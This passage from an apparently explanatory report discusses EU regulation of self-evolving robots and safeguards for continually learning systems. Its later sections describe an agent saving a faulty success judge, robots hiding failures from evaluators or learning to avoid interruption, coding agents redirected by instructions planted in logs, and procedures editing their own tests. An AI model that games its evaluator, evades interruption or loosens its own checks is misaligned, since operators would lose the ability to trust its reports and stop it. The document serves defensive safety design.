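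Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, uses a similar phrase to cover control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy, whether or not they perform a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs safety functions must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

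For all control systems, the Regulation also prohibits the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a "learning phase". It therefore permits learning but limits what learning may change.

### Does a frozen network count?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The main dispute is about a network that engineers train once, freeze and install. Its behaviour came from learning, but it does not learn in use.

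On the narrow reading, such a network is not self-evolving. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), a presentation by two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, excludes a system that is fully trained and no longer develops. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (Metalltechnische Industrie, 2026), from the Austrian metal industry, takes the same view and cites recital 55 of the Regulation's preamble. That recital excludes software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

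Intertek (2025), a testing company, defends the wide reading, in which it has a commercial interest because it sells conformity services. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, whenever the training took place, and it includes reinforcement-learning systems frozen before sale. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK machinery legislation*, likewise expects any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need a notified body.

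Gorenflos López takes neither side. He treats the recital as describing one extreme and software that can learn and has no finite set of functions as the other, with many gradations possible in between. A frozen network falls in between because it can't learn, but nobody programmed its responses one by one.

In the legal study *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) also notes that the Regulation doesn't explain how behaviour evolves. He generally takes the phrase to mean self-learning, and worries mainly that a robot may learn behaviour that its original risk assessment didn't cover. That concern applies much more to a system that learns in use than to one that no longer learns.

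The wording favours the narrow reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, and the second would add nothing if every trained network were self-evolving. The drafting history also supports this reading, though less clearly. The annex to the European Commission's original proposal listed software "including AI systems", which would have covered a frozen network. The final text dropped that term, perhaps to narrow the category or perhaps, as Mahler suggests, to avoid depending on a fixed definition of AI.

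The purpose of the rule favours the wide reading. Recital 54, as Mahler quotes it, justifies stricter treatment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can be as opaque as one that keeps learning. The Regulation reserves Part A for products with a serious potential risk that meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both conditions could apply to a frozen person-detector. The narrow reading still seems more natural, but an authority could disagree with a manufacturer that relies on it.

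The Commission has not yet settled the matter in guidance. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's official guide, reported in November 2026 that four draft chapters were available. The chapter on AI safety functions was missing because the drafting group had not fully approved it. The published chapter on control systems covers cyberattacks and software logs, but not the rule about the learning phase. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

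Standards bodies have concentrated on how to assess learned components, which doesn't settle what "self-evolving behaviour" means in law. IBF Solutions describes a 2021 technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5, on machine learning and machinery safety. The draft of a new EN ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, includes content from that report and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour. A 2024 report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes methods for using AI within safety functions.

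Both readings also depend on learning and use being easy to separate. RMA changes a robot's gait within a second without changing any weights, and RoboTTT changes some weights at every step but discards the changes when the episode ends. If a safety function worked in either way, one could argue either that its behaviour evolves in use or that it only responds to recent inputs, as its designers intended.

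### Three robots under the two readings

| Robot | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a frozen, learned person-detector that stops it | Outside Part A, possibly in Part B | Part A, notified body required |
| Fleet robot with a policy updated weekly, behind a conventional safety controller | Policy outside Part A | Policy outside Part A, but Annex III's rules on self-evolving control apply |
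| Robot with a safety function that retrains on site | Part A, notified body required | Part A, notified body required |

For the arm with the person-detector, much can depend on how the product is sold. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", so a company that sells the detector separately would need a notified body even on the narrow reading, unless harmonised standards covered everything relevant. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-safety body, reports that harmonised standards for AI under the Regulation are not yet available, so for now the two readings may lead to the same outside check.

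The two readings could lead to different results if the arm's manufacturer builds its own detector into the machine. Part A has a separate entry for built-in systems, but the Part B entry for person-detectors has no matching entry for built-in ones. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer could plausibly certify the whole arm itself, including the network that decides whether to stop it. On the wide reading, a notified body would have to assess that network. If Gorenflos López is right about the gradations, the question can't be settled until the guide comes out.

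The fleet robot's policy can change every week without triggering Part A, because a conventional controller performs the safety function. This holds only if the controller provides all the protection that the risk assessment relies on. If the policy has to recognise a person and slow the robot down, it is performing a safety function, and the dispute about frozen networks applies again.

The manufacturer still has to consider the updates, and Launer and Karrasch advise accounting for planned software changes at the design stage. On the wide reading, the learned policy also falls under the stricter rules in Annex III, including the limit on its task and movement space. Mahler points out that this limit is hard to fix in advance, because the customer often decides what a robot does and where, and may later fit a new hand or assign a new job.

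Under both readings, the safety function that retrains on site falls in Part A. The notified body would learn little about next month's weights by checking one set, so it would also have to assess the limits on retraining. The robot could not lawfully change its own safety rules in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a detector might be allowed to learn to recognise a new uniform, but not to reduce the distance at which it stops the arm if that would put people at risk.

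### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is more specific about learning after sale. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Mücke and Hubert (2025) find that an object detector that engineers train once offline lacks it, but such a detector can still be an AI system under the Act.

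The Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a person-detector that retrains on its own outputs may miss a crouching worker and store the image as an example of an empty floor, which makes it more likely to miss the next crouching worker.

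Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified after certification. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

These rules will not apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own high-risk rules start on the same day for AI in the other products they cover directly, and on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education.

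The transfer may leave out Article 43, the part most relevant to updates. The provisions that the Omnibus says the new machinery requirements must reflect include Article 15, with its rule on feedback loops, and the duty to keep technical documentation, but not Article 43. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, so a manufacturer might argue that a general intention to keep improving the robot from fleet data is enough.

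The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects who will have to meet the new requirements. Under the Act, AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product. A narrow reading of "self-evolving" can remove the need for outside assessment and, with it, the high-risk status. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) set out a general method for classification and allow for more detailed guidance on particular sectors.

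Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Omnibus leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until August 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record of why. The Machinery Regulation does require some records and limits on learning, but it lacks the Act's detailed rules on data and quality management. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for AI in products other than machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028.

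### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have described in more detail what an approved change involves. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

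An FDA plan also has to state whether software or people will make each change, and whether all devices will get the same change or each will adapt to its own site. These details would separate the weekly fleet update from the safety function that retrains on site, even if both used the same learning method. The term "self-evolving" separates them only by whether they perform a safety function.

A similar plan for the robot that retrains on site might allow changes to the detector's weights but not to its stopping distance. It would specify which images the detector may learn from, set a test that each version must pass, and require the robot to keep the old version if the new one fails. A test showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 would need about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. Later versions would need a fresh set of cases if the detector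 had learned from the first.

The UK medical regulator MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that such plans appeal to regulators because AI devices may need frequent updates, and their behaviour depends on data and on where people use them. The same is true of robots. But a medical device usually has a narrow purpose and a measurable result, such as finding a tumour in a scan. A general-purpose robot may get a new task every week, and its manufacturer can't easily test for tasks that customers haven't thought of yet.

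Medical regulation also has a more precise term for learning in use. *Marktzugang von kontinuierlich lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin*, from the German technical association VDE, defines continuous learning as incremental training during a system's operation phase. That definition would clearly exclude the frozen detector and include the safety function that retrains on site. The weekly fleet update is less clear, because the robots are in operation but the training happens on a central server.

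In terms of the two equations, a change plan allows the learner, $x$, to change while the approved improvement procedure, $\varphi$, stays fixed. If the robot rewrote its own training method or loosened the test for new versions, it would be changing $\varphi$, and the manufacturer could no longer rely on the plan unless the plan also covered those changes. The robot would count as "self-evolving" under the Machinery Regulation both before and after that step.

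## How the label affects safety and control decisions

The label "self-improving" stays the same when a robot starts rewriting its own tests, so it is little help in choosing safeguards. It could also do harm by leading people to guard against a kind of change the robot doesn't make and overlook one it does. Experiments show that wording alters how people judge a machine, but the participants were mostly members of the public, not the engineers who decide how to test a robot. The claim that wording also leads to the wrong safeguards is therefore an inference.

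### What a name does to judgment

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to AI researchers giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that such names describe what the programmer wants the code to do, not what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's warning that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", and finds the same habit in the names of AI tests. For example, a good score on a test named after reading led to headlines about computers reading better than people.

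Roboticists also name components after what they hope the components will do. A "success detector" detects only what its sensors and training allow, and a routine called "safe reset" may have been safe only with the robot's previous gripper.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested how ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions affect people's perceptions of it. Each of 397 people saw one term and rated what it brought to mind. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "machine learning", an "automated system" or an "algorithm", but less controllable than a "robot" or a "computer program". The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 14% in perceived controllability.

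In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a manager or a machine either assigned maintenance work or evaluated an employee. Readers trusted the machine less when the story called it "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". But the effect depended on the task. Of all the terms tested, "sophisticated statistical model" led to the most trust for evaluating an employee and the least for assigning work. In the first experiment, the terms made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, perhaps because the comparison made them think of the system only as "not a human".

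*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports the related finding that users' ratings of a language model followed their expectations more closely than the model's performance.

The closest parallel to robots comes from cars. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five systems that steer and control speed but still need an attentive driver. Each person heard two of the five names and said which activities would be safe with the system on. People were most likely to call each activity safe when the name was "Autopilot". *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reports that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names. Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers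 who let go of the wheel, since it watched their gaze instead, so people evidently judged safety more by the names than by how the systems worked.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* attributes differences between owners of such cars to the systems' design and advertising as well as their names, and possibly to who buys each car. California regulators still acted on the name. A December 2025 decision required Tesla to stop using "Autopilot" in its California marketing or lose its licences there for 30 days, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that it stopped.

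Direct tests of the labels "self-learning robot" and "self-evolving" are hard to find, and Langer and colleagues tested neither. The car survey suggests that a name implying that a machine looks after itself will make people more willing to leave it unsupervised. But "self-evolving" could about as plausibly alarm them into watching it more closely.

### Matching safeguards to changes

Different changes to a robot create different hazards. The following table draws mainly on the surveys by Zhou and colleagues and Luo and colleagues.

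| What changes | Typical hazard | Main checks | When the checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour within a task | An unsafe movement while the robot adapts | Action filter, backup controller | The filter's model of the robot is wrong, or no safe movement is left |
| The policy's weights | Dangerous practice, or the loss of a skill or precaution | Limits on practice, regression tests, staged release | The tests omit a condition that the robot later meets |
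| The success detector | Training on failures labelled as successes | An evaluator the system cannot alter | The evaluator's sensors miss the fault, or its verdicts guide too many choices |
| Harness code | A routine that runs at the wrong moment, or an agent with too much access | Compatibility checks, restricted permissions, rollback | The damage is physical, or the restored code no longer fits the other parts |
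| The improvement procedure | Riskier experiments and looser acceptance of later updates | Fixed safety rules, a comparison of the robots that each procedure produces | The harm takes longer to appear than the comparison lasts |

An action filter sits between the policy and the motors and blocks or alters any movement that would take the robot out of a safe region. Suppose that an arm moves towards a person at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $b$. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop before contact only if the distance $d$ satisfies

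$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 cm to stop. If someone fits a heavier tool that halves the braking rate, the arm needs 20 cm, and a safety filter that still uses the old braking rate will let it get too close to stop in time. The filter can fail even if the policy hasn't changed.

Luo and colleagues describe the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which software switches to a baseline controller as a backup when the learned controller issues a potentially unsafe command. The software retrains the learned controller and later returns control to it. Its developers tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The approach depends on switching while the machine can still recover, and on a backup that still works in the current conditions, since a controller designed for a dry floor may not stop a robot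 that is already sliding on oil.

Both safeguards can also hide a policy that is getting worse. If the filter corrected one movement in 1,000 last month and corrects one in 20 now, the robot may look just as safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore want logs to record both the movement the policy proposed and the one the robot made.

### Practice, retraining and release

A robot that practises must try movements whose results it doesn't know, so it can do harm before there is a new policy to inspect. Luo and colleagues describe how these errors can compound: a robot crushes an object while exploring, a revised reset procedure leaves the object out of the gripper's reach, and a success detector misses the damage, so the robot keeps the attempt as useful experience.

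Safe exploration means limiting what the robot may try. In one method that Zhou and colleagues cite, software tuned a quadrotor's controller by predicting how each setting would perform and testing only those predicted to stay above a safety threshold. Other methods also check that the robot can get back from wherever a trial takes it. These predictions hold only in conditions like those in which the data were collected. If the robot or its surroundings change, the set of permitted trials may have to shrink, and if no trial is safe, practice has to stop.

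Another approach, constrained policy optimisation, keeps the expected cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit while the policy learns. Because the limit applies to the average, individual accidents can still happen. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 attempts, a robot that hits and injures someone on the 400th attempt may still meet it.

A regression test checks whether a new policy can still do what the old one could. An average score is not enough, because large gains on most tasks can offset a loss on a critical one, such as stopping when a person's hand is in the way. Luo and colleagues recommend testing each task separately.

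Rejecting bad updates can also help performance. In one simulated study, an agent that accepted every revision of a robot's harness made the harness worse within a few rounds, while keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised success on unseen tests from 51% to 67%. But a strict rule can stop learning altogether. In a synthetic pushing task, Ma and Wu found that a conservative statistical test accepted no updates, while a more permissive one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, accepting every update produced better learning than either test. That result concerns performance, and a developer might still reasonably accept less learning to avoid an injury.

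Staged release limits the damage from an update that passes its tests but is still bad. The developer tries it in simulation, then on a guarded robot, then on a few robots at work, and only then on the whole fleet. Suppose four robots in the 96-robot phone-packing fleet get a new policy first. At that fleet's pace, they make about 60 attempts an hour. A fault that affects 5% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that hour, since $1-0.95^{60}\approx0.95$. For a fault that affects one attempt in 1,000, the chance is only 6%. The trial also has to resemble the rest of the fleet's work, because a policy that has adapted to one robot's surroundings, as the stool-assembly policy had, can fail badly elsewhere.

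### Remembering a skill and forgetting a limit

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot that retains its old skills also retains its old precautions. They used three simulated robots whose bodies or tasks kept changing. One was an arm that had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug in the way.

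The comparison covered eight methods, although one was unsuitable for the arm. These four show the main pattern. Forgetting is how much success the arm had lost by the time it returned to a task, and cost is the mug's total tilt during training.

| Method on the mug tasks | Success | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
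| Constrained policy optimisation | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Elastic weight consolidation with a safety penalty | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reduced forgetting but not the safety cost. The cost appeared to rise, but it varied so much between runs and tasks that the rise may be chance. The result was similar for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. The same protection lowered its forgetting score from 0.022 to 0.008, while its average number of speed violations rose from 9,181 to 11,062. The robot was rewarded for running fast, so remembering how to run well gave it more opportunity to break the limit.

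Adding a safety penalty changed what the robot learned to value. The training reward became

$$\tilde r=r-5C$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $C$ is the safety cost. Speed violations by the four-legged robot fell to 312, and it still ran reasonably well. On the mug tasks, however, the method kept costs low largely at the expense of doing the job.

The safety cost of the arm trained by constrained policy optimisation jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came back. The rule about the mug stayed the same throughout. A test of the finished policy would miss these spikes because they occur while the robot is relearning.

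Coursey and colleagues worked only in simulation and penalised unsafe behaviour without forbidding it. They also told the software when a task had changed, but real changes can be harder to notice. An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), found that an agent with elastic weight consolidation forgot less than a safety-constrained one but ignored safety to earn more reward.

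A stronger guarantee is possible in small problems. *SafeAdapt* (2026) restricts new training to a region of weights that provably preserves safe behaviour on the original task. The method must cover every safety-critical state, which is feasible only when the possible states and actions are finite and discrete, unlike those of a robot arm reaching around a kitchen.

### Protecting the evidence of success

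A false success label can do a lot of damage even without dramatic self-modification. In SEAR, a simulated system that Luo and colleagues review, an agent explored tasks by itself, and in one run it saved a program for judging success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program judged successful, 91% had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program.

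The usual remedy is a protected evaluator, meaning one that the learning system cannot alter. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the system also cannot read the evaluator's tests or train on them. The evaluator might use its own force sensor, physical trials the system has not seen, or inspection by a person. ENPIRE's locked scoring programs offer part of this protection.

Locking the evaluator's code does not protect the sensor data it uses. If a robot moves its camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view, the evaluator can record a false success. The evaluator also needs a way to detect the relevant hazard, such as a force sensor for the itch-scratching robot.

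Even a good evaluator can become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a system produces 20 policies, each with a true success rate of 80%, and the evaluator tests each one 50 times. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, by luck. If the system keeps that policy and reports the same score, it will seem to have improved by about 10 points. Testing the chosen policy again on new trials would correct the error, because its expected score is still 80%.

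Human rescues create another kind of false label. If an operator catches a slipping object and finishes the lift, recording the whole attempt as a success rewards the robot for the grasp that slipped. TORL-VLA, which its developers tested on real robots, doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions for a success that follows a human takeover. Interrupting a robot that earns reward for finishing a task may also teach it to avoid interruption. According to Luo and colleagues, some learning methods, including Q-learning, don't have this bias.

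### When code or the procedure changes

A new version of the harness can be dangerous even if the policy is identical. A recovery routine might open the gripper while it still holds a glass, or be written for an older format of sensor readings. Zhou and colleagues' KnowBody system handles one such dependency. When its estimate of the robot's body changes, it suspends any rule that relies on that estimate until it has checked the rule again.

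A coding agent also brings ordinary computer-security risks. A log or web page it reads may contain instructions that redirect it. Luo and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the files, tools, network access and motor control that the current experiment needs. A separate service should control the emergency stop, the workspace limits and the release of updates. Rolling back the software can't undo physical damage, so limits on force and speed have to be in place before the first trial.

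Edits to the improvement procedure are harder to check because their effects appear in later robots. For example, if a revised procedure stops recording human takeovers, the next policy may look safe only because people kept rescuing it. Zhou and colleagues would therefore also compare the old and revised procedures on safety, with the same safety rules and human supervision for both. The comparison would include the trials that each procedure runs along the way. The procedure should not be able to change the requirements it has to meet.

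Mathematical proofs can show that some changes of this kind are safe. Fulton and Platzer's method, which Zhou and colleagues cite, revises a robot's models and control logic together with their safety proofs, and discards models that the robot's experience contradicts. The guarantee holds only if at least one candidate model is accurate, and it does not extend to arbitrary edits of a training program.

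### Certified once, updated 500 times

Loose language understates the hazard when it makes a robot that is still changing sound like a finished product. A company might call its weekly retraining "maintenance", or say a robot has a "frozen model" when a small controller on top of that model keeps learning, as in RL Token. A customer who hears either phrase could believe that last year's safety test still applies.

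Repetition matters even when every update is fairly safe. Let a round include both the practice and the use of the resulting policy, and let $\delta_k$ be an upper bound on the probability of harm in round $k$. Over $K$ rounds, the probability of at least one harmful event satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{harm in any round})\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

If the risk is at most 0.1% per round, the total risk over 500 rounds is at most $500\times0.001=0.5$, or 50%. If each round carried exactly a 0.1% risk, independently of the others, the total would be $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. A robot that updates every night would reach 500 rounds in under a year and a half.

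The sum holds whether or not the rounds are independent, but each bound must be valid for the robot as it is in that round. An estimate from the first policy isn't reliable for the hundredth. The sum must also include rejected updates, since a robot can hurt someone while testing an updated policy.

Keeping the total risk below 1% over 500 rounds, with the same bound on each, would require a risk of no more than one in 50,000 per round. Even if a round contained only one attempt, showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about 150,000 attempts without harm. The phone-packing fleet would need more than four days of continuous work to make that many attempts, and it would have to repeat the test after every update that made the old results irrelevant.

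Safeguards that don't depend on the learned weights are therefore especially valuable. If a robot's motors are too weak to injure anyone, a change to its learned policy won't make them dangerous unless someone alters the hardware or gives the robot a sharp tool. For safeguards that do depend on the weights, Zhou and colleagues suggest working out which assumptions an update has broken and concentrating new tests on those. This is sensible, but it relies on people or software recognising which assumptions have changed.

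### Guarding against the wrong machine

Overstating what robots change about themselves can direct safety work at the wrong risks. Someone who hears that a fleet is "self-evolving" may imagine machines rewriting their own goals, and ask for containment and a ban on self-modification. In Collective Experience Learning, such a ban would change almost nothing, because the robots cannot edit the formulas that train them. The dangers are more ordinary: a mistaken verdict from an operator, a movement command that arrives after a robot has restarted, or an update that suits one workplace but fails in the others. Reviewers who looked only for runaway self-modification could approve this fleet without checking for any of these problems.

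No study shows how often reviewers make this mistake, and a capable reviewer would probably ask what the robot does. But reviewers who do make it spend time on an imagined hazard that they could have spent on a real one. A description such as "retrains its packing policy every day on attempts that operators have judged" is longer than "self-evolving", but it shows reviewers that they should check the operators' verdicts and test each day's policy.

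Coding agents already edit rewards and training code, and PhysEvo revises the tools it uses to diagnose its own faults. If developers wait for proof of recursive improvement before they protect the evaluator and the emergency stop, a system may already have been able to change both. It is much easier to separate these permissions when building the software than to find every route around them later. An edited procedure can also be dangerous even if it isn't an improvement. SEAR's faulty judge made learning worse, and a change that weakened a safety check could injure someone on its first use.

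The reply is convincing for systems that can write to their own training or testing code. It justifies strict limits on that access now, without requiring a prediction of how quickly such systems will improve. It is a much weaker reason to make recursion the main concern for a fleet whose training formulas are fixed, where supervised practice and staged release would prevent more harm. Many of the protections overlap, since an evaluator that a coding agent can't rewrite will also catch ordinary labelling errors. According to Luo and colleagues, testing such protections over several generations of a physical system that revises its own learning procedure remains an open problem.
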